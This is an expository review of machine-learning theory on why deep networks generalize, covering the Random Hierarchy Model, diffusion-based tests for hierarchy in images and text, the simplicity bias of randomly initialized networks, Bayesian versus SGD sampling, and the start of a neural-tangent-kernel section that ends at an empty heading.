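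Every class and every hidden symbol has m possible replacements, called synonyms, and the generator chooses among them at random each time. No group of s symbols can replace more than one class or hidden symbol, so anyone with the list of rules can work back from the string to the class. Cagnetta and colleagues also draw the rules at random, before generating any data, and then keep them fixed. Drawing a new set of rules gives a different task with the same overall structure.

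A small example has two classes, L = 2, s = 2, m = 2 and three symbols at each level. The hidden symbols are X, Y and Z, and the visible ones are a, b and c.

- Class 1 becomes XY or ZX.
- Class 2 becomes YX or XZ.
- X becomes aa or bc.
- Y becomes ab or ca.
- Z becomes bb or ac.

A class 1 string might start as ZX. Replacing Z with bb and X with bc then gives bbbc. Each class has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 strings, so 16 of the 81 possible four-letter strings occur. Changing one letter can change the class. For example, aaab comes from XY and belongs to class 1, while aaac comes from XZ and belongs to class 2. The target function is not smooth, so a preference for smooth functions would not explain how a network learns it.

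### Finding the hidden symbols by counting

A learner without the rules can still find the synonyms, by counting how often each pair of letters occurs with each class. For the first two letters of the 16 strings, the counts are these:

| First pair | Hidden symbol | Strings in class 1 | Strings in class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | X | 2 | 2 |
| bc | X | 2 | 2 |
| ab | Y | 0 | 2 |
| ca | Y | 0 | 2 |
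| bb | Z | 2 | 0 |
| ac | Z | 2 | 0 |

Synonyms have equal counts because the class affects only which hidden symbol occurs, and the choice between synonyms is random. Grouping the pairs with equal counts therefore recovers X, Y and Z, apart from their names. The learner can then rewrite every four-letter string as two hidden symbols. Only four of these two-symbol strings exist, and each belongs to one class, so the learner can also classify strings that were not in its training set. If the training set contained aaab with class 1, then bcab must also be in class 1, because bc is a synonym of aa. With more levels, the learner counts, groups and rewrites again until only the class is left.

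Counts from a limited training set are noisy, and Cagnetta and colleagues use this to estimate how many examples a learner needs. A path from the class down to one particular group of visible symbols passes through L rules, with m choices at each, which makes m^L possible paths. They are spread over m·v different groups, so each group gets m^L/(mv) of them on average. Because the rules are random, the number differs between groups by a relative amount of about 1/√(m^L/(mv)). These differences are the signal. In a training set of P examples, about P/(n_c·m·v) belong to a given class and have a given group in a given place, so chance alone makes the counts vary by a relative amount of about 1/√(P/(n_c·m·v)). The signal stands out from this noise once P exceeds

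n_c · m^L.

The number of symbols, v, cancels out. The argument is heuristic: it treats the m^L choices as independent and assumes that m is large.

Gradient descent can have the same effect as counting, although network training contains no explicit instruction to count. Cagnetta and colleagues show this for a simplified two-layer network whose input is a single group of symbols. The first training step changes each hidden unit's response to a group by an amount that depends only on how often the group occurs with each class. Synonyms therefore produce the same response once there are enough examples to make the counts accurate.

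### How many examples deep and shallow networks need

Cagnetta and colleagues then trained convolutional networks with L + 1 layers and measured how many examples the networks needed to reach a tenth of the test error of random guessing. This number closely followed n_c·m^L, whatever the value of v. Fully connected networks with more than L layers gave similar results, so convolution is not essential here.

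They also swapped groups of symbols for their synonyms and measured how much each layer's activity changed. From the second layer on, the networks became insensitive to swaps of the lowest-level synonyms at the same training set size where the test error fell. Insensitivity to higher-level swaps appeared only in correspondingly later layers, as would be expected if the networks rewrite the string level by level.

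Two-layer networks did far worse. They needed a fixed share of all possible inputs to cut the error by just 30% compared with random guessing. There are n_c·m^((d−1)/(s−1)) possible inputs, where d = s^L is the length of the string. If s = 2 and m, v and n_c are equal, this comes to m^(s^L). The next table gives both quantities for s = 2 and m = v = n_c = 4.

| Levels | Symbols per input | Examples for a deep network, n_c·m^L | All possible inputs, m^(s^L) |
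|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 4 | 64 | 256 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 65,536 |
| 4 | 16 | 1,024 | about 4.3 billion |

Without the factor n_c, the figures for three levels are m^L = 64 and m^(s^L) = 65,536. All these numbers leave out constant factors, and the law for deep networks is only meant to be accurate for large m. Cagnetta and colleagues measured that law for several depths. They tested two-layer networks only on data with two levels, so the claim that these networks need a fixed share of the inputs when the data has more levels is an extrapolation.

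The data are the same for both kinds of network, so the hierarchy alone can't explain why one succeeds and the other fails. Depth alone can't explain it either. Cagnetta and colleagues also trained deep networks in the lazy regime, in which the weights barely move from their starting values and the layers learn no new features. The number of examples these networks needed grew exponentially with the length of the input, even when their architecture matched the tree of rules exactly.

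Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* that a deep convolutional network with L layers can learn such data from about m^L examples, multiplied by factors that become unimportant as the inputs get longer. They train the layers one after another, starting with the one that reads the visible symbols. Each layer learns to estimate the probability of each class from a single group of symbols. Synonyms lead to nearly the same estimate, so the next layer can use the estimates as input in place of the hidden symbols.

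The proof requires the designer of the network to know s, so that the filters line up with the groups. Every symbol must have exactly m replacements, and no group may have two meanings or be much rarer than average. At every level, groups that are not synonyms must imply measurably different class probabilities. Ren and colleagues prove that randomly drawn rules very probably meet this last condition, though only for certain combinations of m, s, v and L and with a slight restriction on the draw. The proof doesn't cover ordinary training, which adjusts all layers at once. It also doesn't cover the failure of shallow networks, for which the evidence is still heuristic arguments and the measurements with two levels.

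### What the network has to predict

The number of examples needed to learn the hierarchy also depends on the training task. Many current systems learn without labels, by predicting missing parts of their input. Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026), in *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*, compare two versions of this task on the Random Hierarchy Model. A network that predicts missing visible symbols needs about v·m^(L+1) examples to recover all the hidden levels below the class. A learner that predicts its own internal representation of the missing part needs only about v·m³, at any depth. With v = 8, m = 4 and ten levels, that is about 34 million examples against 512, again ignoring constant factors.

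The reason is the distance between symbols in the tree. Each unlearned rule between two symbols weakens their correlation, which multiplies the number of examples needed by m. A visible symbol is many rules away from a high-level one. But once a learner has worked out one level, it can use that level's symbols to predict nearby symbols of the same level, which are always three rules away.

Korchinski and colleagues proved the result for an algorithm that groups symbols by what they predict, under assumptions similar to those of Ren and colleagues. In a neural network with a similar design, they found that the number of examples needed grew as m to the power 2.9, close to the predicted 3. An existing training method, data2vec, scaled in the same way. None of these methods works if the rules allow every possible string, because the inputs are then indistinguishable from random noise and only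 the labels reveal the hierarchy.

### Hierarchies that defeat deep networks

The counting method fails if the parts individually carry no information about the class. Suppose that in the small example class 1 becomes XX or YY and class 2 becomes XY or YX, so that only the combination of the two hidden symbols determines the class. X and Y are then equally common in both positions and both classes, so the counts are the same for every pair of letters that occurs.

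Cagnetta and colleagues created larger datasets of this kind by choosing rules that make every group of symbols equally common in every class, at every level. Deep convolutional networks also failed on these datasets. Even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs, their error on the rest was close to that of random guessing, particularly with more than two symbols per level. The networks had the right depth and the data were just as hierarchical as before, but the lower levels no longer correlated with the label.

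The target function's Kolmogorov complexity is no higher, either. For s = 2, L = 3 and m = v = n_c = 4, specifying which of four symbols each of 16 pairs stands for takes 32 bits per level, or 96 bits in all, with or without correlations. There are at most 2^96 sets of rules, so by the classical bound for finite classes of functions, a learner that tried them all and kept one that fit would need only about 700 random examples to get its error rate below 10% with 95% probability. The examples therefore contain enough information in both cases, but gradient descent finds the rules only when the lower levels give it a signal to follow. As with the shuffled photographs, a general bias toward short programs can't explain the difference. The deep networks favour hierarchical functions whose parts are informative on their own.

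Li and Mossel (2025), in *Noise Sensitivity and Learning Lower Bounds for Hierarchical Functions*, show that weak signals are typical of deep hierarchies when the inputs are independent. They consider trees of functions that each differ from a linear function by at least some fixed amount. The output becomes more sensitive to small random changes in the input as the tree gets deeper. Parity, which is whether the number of ones is odd or even, is an extreme case. A tree with five levels can compute the parity of 32 bits by combining them in pairs. If each bit flips independently with 5% probability, the correlation between the old and new outputs is 0.9^32, or about 0.03.

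Li and Mossel use this sensitivity to derive lower limits on the resources needed to train fully connected networks with a noisy form of gradient descent. In general, these limits grow exponentially with the number of levels. Because the number of levels grows only as the logarithm of the number of inputs, this growth is polynomial in the number of inputs, as is that of the m^L examples in the Random Hierarchy Model. If the component functions have no correlation with linear functions, as with parity, the limits grow exponentially with the number of inputs, and training soon becomes infeasible.

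Extra labels can supply the missing signal. Daniely (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, considers examples with many labels each, such as "curved line", "wheel" and "car", where every label is a simple function of the input or of simpler labels. He proves that a residual network, in which each layer adds its result to its input, can learn all the labels efficiently if its layers train one after another, even without information about which labels are simple. Some of these functions are probably impossible to learn from the final label alone. Daniely suggests that people have filled the internet with such intermediate labels, and that this helps explain the success of large language models. However, his proof assumes that every example has all its correct labels, and he acknowledges that real examples usually have just one.

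Tomaso Poggio and his collaborators make a more general argument from hierarchy. In *Position*, Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) call a function compositionally sparse if it combines a manageable number of functions that each depend on only a few variables. They prove that every function a computer can calculate efficiently has this property, essentially because computer circuits consist of small gates. For d inputs and an error of ε, a deep network with the same structure as the combination needs on the order of d/ε² weights, whereas a network with one hidden layer can need (1/ε)^d. *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024) gives the path of a mass under the gravity of many others as an example of a function that does not come from a few functions of a few variables. But a simulation that adds up the forces between pairs of masses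 in small time steps does seem to fit the definition. A more serious problem is that the property is so common that even cryptographic functions have it, and under standard assumptions no efficient method can learn those from examples. Danhofer and colleagues accept this, so their argument explains why deep networks can represent useful functions but not why training finds them.

### Do real images and text have such a hierarchy?

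Cagnetta and colleagues apply their formula to CIFAR10 as a rule of thumb. With ten classes, three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms per symbol, it gives roughly 1,000 to 30,000 examples, comparable to what modern networks need. This match is weak support because they chose reasonable values for the number of levels and synonyms instead of measuring them, and the range is wide.

The Random Hierarchy Model doesn't capture everything that helps networks classify CIFAR10 photographs. In the model, a shallow network does little better than guessing until it has trained on a substantial share of all possible inputs. Yet Zhang and colleagues' network with one hidden layer got about half of the CIFAR10 test images right after training on a tiny share of all possible photographs. The photographs must therefore also contain simpler clues to the class. *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*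 (2019) describes this as a common pattern in real data, where shallow networks already do well and deeper ones do better. On CIFAR10, hierarchy is thus a more plausible explanation for the advantage of deep networks over shallow ones than for the roughly 40 percentage points above chance that a shallow network already achieves.

There is some evidence that photographs contain something like synonyms. Petrini (2023), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks*, found that networks whose output changes less when an image is slightly deformed tend to classify images more accurately. An eye that is a little wider or further to the left is still an eye, much as aa and bc both stand for X. But photographs could contain such interchangeable versions without having several levels of parts.

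More direct tests use diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise in many small steps. Researchers add a certain amount of noise to a photograph and let the model remove it, which produces a new picture. Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, calculated what ideal noise removal would do to data from the Random Hierarchy Model. As the noise increases, the low-level symbols change gradually. If the rules exclude enough strings, the class stays the same up to a threshold and then suddenly becomes unpredictable. Beyond the threshold, an example whose class has changed can still contain low-level parts of the original example.

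They observed the same pattern in ImageNet photographs. The class changed abruptly when they added noise until the image was about halfway to pure noise and then removed it. A picture of a dog could turn into a jaguar with the dog's paws and ears. To measure the effect on 10,000 images, they compared the activity in each layer of an image classifier before and after this process. As they added more noise, activity in the early layers changed smoothly, while the similarity of the final outputs dropped sharply. This test partly presupposes the structure it is meant to detect, because it uses the classifier's layers as stand-ins for the levels of the hierarchy. The network that removes the noise also has an architecture that resembles the ideal calculation for a tree, which might contribute to the pattern.

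A second test measures which parts of an example change together. If a high-level symbol changes, everything below it can change too, so near the threshold the changes should come in large blocks. In *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models*, Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues (2024) ran this test on 300 Wikipedia passages, each 128 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). They masked some of the tokens and had a text diffusion model fill them in, 50 times for each level of masking. With little masking, only isolated words changed. The changes were correlated over the longest distance, 7 to 8 tokens, when about 60% of the tokens were masked, and over shorter distances when more were masked. For ImageNet pictures, the correlation distance showed a similar peak at 60 to 70% of the way to pure noise.

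As a control, the same paper repeats the analysis for Gaussian data with a power-law spectrum, like that of photographs but without a hierarchy. The correlated regions kept growing all the way to pure noise, so correlations between pairs of pixels alone do not produce the peak. This control makes the experiment the best evidence of the group, although it excludes only one alternative. Real structure may also be less regular than a tree with fixed branching. Sclocchi and colleagues note that grammar is approximately tree-like in most languages, but that it is unclear how well a tree captures meaning, and that realistic models may need rules that depend on context. None of these experiments measures the number of levels or synonyms in a real dataset, so they don't show how much a real dataset's hierarchy reduces the number of training examples needed.

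## Boolean functions and the network's built-in preference for simple ones

The experiments with shuffled photographs and artificial hierarchies varied the data or the architecture, but they offered no way to adjust the strength of a network's preference for simple functions. Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all zeros and ones, make this possible. With seven input bits there are 2^7 = 128 possible inputs. A function assigns 0 or 1 to each of them, so a string of 128 bits describes it completely, and there are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, such functions. Researchers can choose a target function of almost any complexity and count how often a network with random weights computes each function.

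### How often random weights give each function

The parameter-function map takes a network's weights to the function the network computes. Many weight settings give the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. The prior over functions, P(f), is the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes f. It depends on the architecture and the distribution the weights are drawn from, but not on any data.

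Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, estimated this prior by brute force. Their network had seven inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one output. The hidden units were rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive sum unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. They drew up to 10^10 random settings of the weights and counted the resulting functions. If all functions were equally likely, the same one would almost certainly never come up twice. Instead, some came up again and again. The r-th most common function had a probability close to

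1 / (r · ln 2^128), or about 1 / (89r).

By this formula, the most common function accounts for about 1.1% of all draws, or more than 100 million out of 10^10. If the formula also holds for functions too rare to appear in the sample, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. Changing the distribution of the weights had very little effect.

All the common functions were simple, with low values on a Lempel–Ziv measure applied to their 128-bit strings. Simpler functions were also more probable when simplicity was measured in other ways, such as by the length of the shortest Boolean formula for the function. Valle Pérez and colleagues found the same relation in a convolutional network with random weights that labelled 1,000 CIFAR10 images. They measured the complexity of each labelling by its critical sample ratio, the share of images whose label a small change in the pixels can alter.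 Labellings with a low ratio were much more probable.

### Why complex functions cannot be common

Valle Pérez and colleagues had expected this pattern because of a general result by Dingle, Camargo and Louis, which also describes how RNA sequences map to folded shapes. Applied to networks, it reads

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f)+b),

where K(f) is an estimate of the function's Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on the map but not on f.

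The idea behind the bound comes from data compression. Anyone who knows the architecture and the distribution of the weights could in principle work out the probability of every function, then give short codewords to likely functions and long ones to unlikely functions. An efficient code of this kind uses about log₂(1/P(f)) bits for the function f. A program can then produce f from its codeword and a description of the network. The shortest program for f can't be longer than this one, so

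K(f) ≤ log₂(1/P(f)) + c,

where c is the number of bits needed to describe the network and the decoding. Rearranging gives P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f)+c), which is the bound with a = 1 and b = c. Other values of a and b allow for the use of a computable proxy in place of true Kolmogorov complexity. If the network has a short description, a common function must have one too.

The bound limits how common complex functions can be, but it doesn't guarantee that simple functions are common. It also doesn't show that a network has any bias, because a map that made all functions equally likely would satisfy it too. For strings of only 128 bits, the constant c could easily be as large as the complexities. The main evidence for the bias is therefore the measured frequencies.

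### Turning the preference down

Valle Pérez and colleagues also trained their network and found that its test error rose with the complexity of the target. This fits the idea that a preference for simple functions helps on simple targets. However, they could not change the preference much, so some other property of the network could have been responsible. Mingard, Rees and colleagues found a way to change the preference in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), the published version of their earlier preprint.

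The researchers used a network with ten layers of 40 units and replaced the ReLUs with tanh, an S-shaped function that is nearly linear around zero and levels off at −1 and 1. They drew the starting weights from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ. When σ is small, the sums inside the network stay near zero, and two similar inputs stay similar from layer to layer. When σ is large, most units sit close to −1 or 1, and a small difference between two inputs grows with every layer, so inputs that differ in one bit can end up with unrelated outputs. Physicists call these the ordered and chaotic regimes. A chaotic network with random weights computes complex functions much more often than an ordered one. Changing σ has little effect in a ReLU network, because multiplying all the weights in a layer by the same positive number mostly rescales the output.

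Mingard and colleagues trained networks with σ = 1 and σ = 8 on 64 of the 128 inputs until they fit all 64, and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any training set of this size. A learner that picks one of these at random does no better than guessing. On simple targets, the σ = 1 network made far fewer errors than the σ = 8 network. The difference shrank as the target became more complex, and on very complex targets both did badly. The two must do equally well when averaged over all possible targets, by the no-free-lunch theorem.

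The functions the networks learned also differed in the expected direction. Mingard and colleagues trained each network from 1,000 random starting points. With σ = 1, the most common learned function was typically simpler than the target, while the σ = 8 network typically learned functions more complex than the target.

In another test with 100 training inputs, they discarded every learned function above a chosen complexity limit. Raising the limit above the target's complexity steadily increased the random learner's error, as the classical theory of capacity predicts. The error of the σ = 1 network hardly changed, because it rarely learned complex functions. In 10,000 samples, the σ = 1 network produced no function that fit the training data with a Lempel–Ziv complexity above about 70, and the σ = 8 network produced none below about 70.

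Mingard and colleagues then trained fully connected tanh networks on 1,000 MNIST digits and 5,000 CIFAR10 images. Larger starting weights and additional layers, which both make a network more chaotic, raised the test error. On MNIST, increasing σ from 1 to 2 also made random networks much more likely to compute complex functions, as measured by the critical sample ratio. When the researchers made the target more complex by replacing a quarter or half of the training labels with wrong ones, the network with the stronger bias toward simple functions lost much of its advantage.

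### Why a slightly weaker preference costs so much

The σ = 8 network is still strongly biased toward simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that its simplest functions are about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. But the average probability is 2^−128, or about 3 × 10^−39, so even these functions have a probability of only about 3 × 10^−14 each. Each complex function is much less probable, but there are so many of them that together they account for most of the probability.

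Each additional bit doubles the number of possible descriptions, so there are about 2^K functions of complexity K. Suppose each has a prior probability proportional to 2^(−αK), where α measures the strength of the bias. All functions of complexity K together then have a weight of

2^K × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1−α)K).

The next table compares the total weight at K = 100 with the weight at K = 0.

| Strength of the bias, α | Weight at K = 100 relative to K = 0 |
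|---|---|
| 0 (all functions equally likely) | about 10^30 |
| 0.8 | about 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 1.2 | about 0.000001 |

At α = 1, the bias exactly cancels the growth in the number of functions, so a random network is equally likely to compute a function of any given complexity. Mingard and colleagues measured this prior over complexity, P(K), and found it nearly flat for σ = 1 but heavily concentrated on complex functions for σ = 8. An α well above 1 would make complex functions hard to find even when fitting the data requires them. Mingard and colleagues could not test this because they were unable to make their networks much more biased than the σ = 1 network.

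A ratio of a million to one sounds decisive, but training data can overcome it. Most complex functions agree with a simple target only by chance, so each training example rules out about half of them, and 20 examples reduce their weight by a factor of a million. Suppose the target has complexity 20. Its weight is 2^(−20α). Nearly all other functions have a complexity close to 128 and a total weight of about 2^(128(1−α)), which m training examples reduce by a factor of 2^m. The target outweighs them when m exceeds

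20α + 128(1 − α).

This comes to 20 examples for α = 1, about 42 for α = 0.8, and all 128 inputs for α = 0. A weaker bias therefore requires more examples but does not rule out generalization. For a target of complexity 128, the same calculation gives 128 examples for every α, which is consistent with both networks' poor results on very complex targets. The calculation is rough because it ignores functions that differ from the target on only a few inputs, which take many more examples to eliminate.

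### Separating the network from the data

Bayes' rule makes the division of labour between network and data explicit. For a training set S,

P(f|S) = P(S|f) · P(f) / P(S).

The posterior, on the left side, is the probability that random weights compute f, given that they fit the training set. The likelihood P(S|f) is 1 if f labels every training example correctly and 0 otherwise. The prior P(f) depends only on the network, and the likelihood depends only on the data.

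As in the classical argument, a function with error rate ε fits m random examples with probability about (1 − ε)^m. With 64 examples, this is about 4% for a function that is wrong on one input in twenty, and about 5 × 10^−20 for one that is wrong on half. Mingard and colleagues could not do the calculation for all 3 × 10^38 functions, so they grouped functions by complexity. For each level, they averaged the likelihoods of the five functions closest to the target that they could find, then multiplied the average by P(K).

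This predicts, without training any network, how complex the learned functions should be. Mingard and colleagues compared the prediction with the functions that trained networks actually learned, for three targets, several training set sizes, and both σ = 1 and σ = 8. It captured the main trends in every case, and using one or fifty functions per level instead of five made little difference. Because the likelihood curves were the same for both networks and each network's prior was the same for all targets, the experiment varied the data and the learner independently. The comparisons on photographs could do this only in part.

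### Measuring the match with one number

The remaining term in Bayes' rule, P(S), is the marginal likelihood. It is the total prior probability of all functions that fit the training set, or equivalently, the chance that a network with random weights labels every training example correctly. P(S) therefore measures how strongly the network's prior favours functions that agree with the data.

It also leads to a limit on test error. Imagine training by drawing random weights again and again until a network fits. This takes 1/P(S) attempts on average. By the classical argument for finite classes, a learner that has tried N functions when it finds one that fits m examples probably has an error rate of at most about (ln N)/m. Substituting 1/P(S) for N gives

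error ≲ ln(1/P(S)) / m.

With 64 examples, a learner with no bias has P(S) = 2^−64. The limit is then 69%, which is worse than guessing, so it guarantees nothing. If the target has a prior probability of 1%, P(S) is at least 0.01 and the limit falls to about 7%.

Valle Pérez and colleagues used a more rigorous version of this limit for networks trained on 10,000 images. They divided the ten classes of each dataset into two groups of five, so random guessing would give an error of 50%. To estimate P(S), they used a Gaussian process, a mathematical model that describes the random outputs of infinitely wide networks. The results, in per cent, were these:

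| Dataset | Convolutional, test error | Convolutional, limit | Fully connected, test error | Fully connected, limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.3 | 13.4 | 3.1 | 16.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 7.1 | 17.5 | 7.0 | 18.8 |
| CIFAR10 | 32.0 | 48.5 | 34.1 | 51.8 |

The limits are correctly highest for CIFAR10, by far the hardest dataset. As Valle Pérez and colleagues randomized more of the labels, P(S) fell by many orders of magnitude, and the limits rose along with the test errors. The same network's preference for simple functions thus matches true labels well and random labels poorly, which is how this account explains Zhang and colleagues' experiment. But for CIFAR10 the limits guarantee almost nothing, even though both networks clearly beat guessing.

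One reason is that P(S) depends on the whole course of learning. It is the probability of the first label, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on through the training set. Poor predictions on the first few hundred examples permanently lower P(S), whereas test error depends only on predictions made after the last example. So a high P(S) guarantees good generalization, but generalization can still be good when P(S) is low.

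### How much of the work does SGD do?

The Bayesian calculation treats training as picking random weights from among those that fit the training data. Real training uses SGD or a similar method. If SGD strongly favours certain functions among those that fit, the prior may not be the main explanation of generalization.

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared SGD with Bayesian sampling. They trained a fully connected network on 10,000 MNIST images to tell even digits from odd, and identified each learned function by its labels for 100 test images, which can be labeled in about 1.3 × 10^30 ways. They sampled a million functions by training with SGD from different random initial weights, and another million from the Bayesian posterior, using a Gaussian process. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.7% of the SGD results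 and 99.96% of the Bayesian ones. A function's probabilities under the two methods were usually within a factor of ten of each other. Average test error was 1.88% with SGD and 1.61% with Bayesian sampling, so SGD had no advantage here.

They found similar agreement for other training methods and for convolutional networks that classified clothing, though it was often less close. The overlap is unlikely to be chance, since only a few tens of functions out of 10^30 made up 90% of the probability under both methods. Still, the Bayesian samples came from a model of infinitely wide networks, not from the network they trained.

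Chiang, Ni and colleagues, in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), sampled real networks instead. Their "guess and check" method draws random weights until a network fits every training example. They report test accuracy comparable to SGD's when there were few training examples. This supports the volume hypothesis, that among weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well take up far more space than those that generalize badly.

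Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced this result to a poor choice of starting weights for SGD. They trained 2,000 small convolutional networks to distinguish the digits 0 and 7 from 16 images. Guess and check averaged 82.8% test accuracy. SGD reached 83.6% with Chiang and colleagues' starting weights but 96.3% with standard, smaller ones. Large weights produce large outputs, so by the time the network classifies every training image correctly, the loss is already tiny and SGD almost stops changing the weights. When Peleg and Hein ran SGD on networks found by guess and check, it nearly always improved their test accuracy, even though they already fitted the training data perfectly.

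This also affects how to interpret the experiment with order and chaos. Peleg and Hein's networks used ReLUs, so larger starting weights made SGD's results worse without changing the prior. In a tanh network, larger weights could both make SGD's results worse and weaken the bias, so the higher test error at σ = 8 doesn't by itself prove that the prior is responsible. The Bayesian prediction is stronger evidence because it reproduces the difference between the two Boolean networks without using SGD. Mingard and colleagues could not calculate this prediction for MNIST and CIFAR10 because the systems are too large, so those results are less conclusive.

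Peleg and Hein also varied network size. Greater width improved the results of SGD but not those of guess and check, so they credit SGD with the benefit of width. Greater depth tended to harm both methods, which suggests that the architecture is responsible. Their experiments used at most 32 training images because the number of guesses needed soon becomes unmanageable. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that in matrix factorization, a simplified model, guess and check gets worse with width but better with depth. The effect of depth is the opposite of what Peleg and Hein found, so it seems to depend on the model and the task.

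Larger training sets require a cleverer way of sampling. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko used a technique from statistical physics that steers a random walk towards rare weight settings and corrects for the steering afterwards. To make this feasible, they allowed only the values 1 and −1 for almost 76,000 weights. For their basic network on MNIST, with ten classes, the test accuracies in per cent were these:

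| Training images | Random weights that fit | SGD | Full gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 55.9 | 58.7 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 78.3 | 83.2 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 81.7 | 88.5 |

With more data, the advantage over random weights fell from 30 percentage points to 13.5 for full gradient descent, which uses all the training examples in every step, and from 27 to 7 for SGD. But whether the training method matters less with more data depends partly on the choice of scale. The error rate of random weights was 1.7 times that of full gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times with 600.

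These results favour the prior as the explanation for why networks generalize at all. Typical random weights that fit a training set of 600 images classify 75% of new digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing, even though no training method helped select them. But networks trained by gradient descent in the same experiment made less than half as many errors, so the prior alone cannot explain how accurate trained networks are.

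### Is it the right kind of simplicity?

Valle Pérez and colleagues found that their complexity measures correlated but differed in which regularities they could detect. They left open which one best captures the regularities of the real world. The Lempel–Ziv measure also depends on the order of the 128 inputs. Swapping two input bits can change a function's score, even though a fully connected network with random weights treats all input bits alike. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) still calls the meaning of "simple" a fundamental obstacle to using the idea in practice. It proposes a measure based on how well polynomials approximate a network's output along paths between data points.

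A function with a short program can still be hard to learn, as parity illustrates. Experiments on seven-bit Boolean functions show a strong correlation between a function's probability and several measures of its simplicity, but they do not show that networks favour every function with a short program.

Sterkenburg and colleagues raise a more basic objection: they know of no theorem that links good generalization to the simplicity of an individual function. Classical theorems link it to a small class of functions, however complex each function in the class may be. In their view, calling a network's bias "Occam's razor" makes a substantial assumption about the world look like a familiar rule of method. They also point out that bounds of the kind Wilson uses, which do apply to individual functions, are tight only if the prior favours the functions that fit the data.

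This last point also applies to the limit based on P(S), but it is a weaker objection there. The architecture and the distribution of the weights determine the prior, so researchers can estimate P(S) for a given dataset without deciding which functions count as simple. If P(S) is high enough, good generalization follows. Simplicity is needed only to explain why P(S) is high for real data, and that explanation assumes that real target functions are simple in roughly the way that networks favour. Mingard and colleagues state this assumption openly. Sterkenburg and colleagues are right that the bias can't justify itself, but their objection doesn't affect the measured match between prior and data.

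### Differences between good networks

A general preference for simple functions does little to explain why one successful architecture outperforms another. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not explain the effects of techniques practitioners use to improve networks, which they estimate at a few percentage points in most cases. But the differences can be much larger. Ivan's convolutional and fully connected networks differed by almost 30 points on CIFAR10.

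The prior over complexity, P(K), gives only the total probability of all functions at each level of complexity, so it cannot explain such a difference. Two networks could have the same flat P(K) and still favour different functions of the same complexity, for example because only one of them is convolutional.

The full prior, P(f), does contain this information. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues compared a convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST with and without max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small region of a layer's output. Adding max-pooling lowered the average test error from 2.25% to 1.96%. The most accurate function they found, with one error in 100 test images, became more probable both in training and in the Bayesian calculation. This shows that the benefit of max-pooling was already present in the prior. However, this account describes the improvement in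 terms of one dataset, and a general measure of simplicity would not have predicted it.

Mingard and colleagues suggest that SGD also lets networks learn new features, which the prior of a very wide network leaves out, and that this helps explain why networks outperform other methods on large datasets. Deep networks whose weights barely change during training do poorly on the Random Hierarchy Model, which shows how much feature learning can matter.

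## Very wide networks: one formula containing both the bias and the task

The prior over functions describes a network's bias completely, but nobody can tabulate it for real images. The bias of very wide networks is easier to describe. As the number of units per layer grows towards infinity, training becomes equivalent to kernel regression, an older statistical method simple enough that theorists can calculate its average test error. Their formula contains the bias and the target function as separate terms, so it shows how the two combine.

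### How a wide network turns into a kernel method

Let f(x; θ) be the network's output for input x when its weights are θ. In a very wide network, so many units contribute to the output that each weight needs to change only slightly to fit the training labels. Over such small changes, the output is almost a linear function of the weights:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + g(x) · (θ − θ₀).

Here θ₀ is the starting weights and g(x) is the gradient, a list of how much the output for x changes per unit change in each weight. The gradient stays almost constant during training, so training amounts to fitting a linear model that uses g(x) in place of the raw pixels.

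In linear models, gradient descent finds the smallest-norm solution, which is a combination of the training inputs. Here it finds the smallest change in the weights that fits every label, and this change is a combination of the gradients g(x₁), …, g(x_n). Leaving aside the network's starting output, the prediction for a new input is

f̂(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + … + a_nK(x, x_n), where K(x, x′) = g(x) · g(x′).

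The numbers a₁ to a_n are chosen so that f̂ fits the training labels. K is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output for x. At infinite width, K no longer depends on which random weights the network started with. Training only the last layer gives a different kernel, which is the kernel of the Gaussian process that Valle Pérez and colleagues used to estimate P(S).

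Any such kernel is a sum over functions φ_i, its eigenfunctions or modes:

K(x, x′) = Σ λ_i φ_i(x) φ_i(x′).

The eigenfunctions are uncorrelated over the distribution of inputs, and each has a mean square of 1. The eigenvalue λ_i is the weight of mode i in the kernel. For example, if the input is two bits, each coded as −1 or 1, and all four inputs are equally likely, the eigenfunctions of a fully connected network are the constant 1, the bits x₁ and x₂, and their product x₁x₂, which is 1 when the bits agree and −1 when they differ. Every function of two bits is a combination of these four.

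The target function can likewise be written as a sum Σ v_iφ_i, where v_i² is the target's power in mode i. The eigenvalues depend on the architecture and the inputs, while the labels affect only the coefficients v_i.

### The formula for test error

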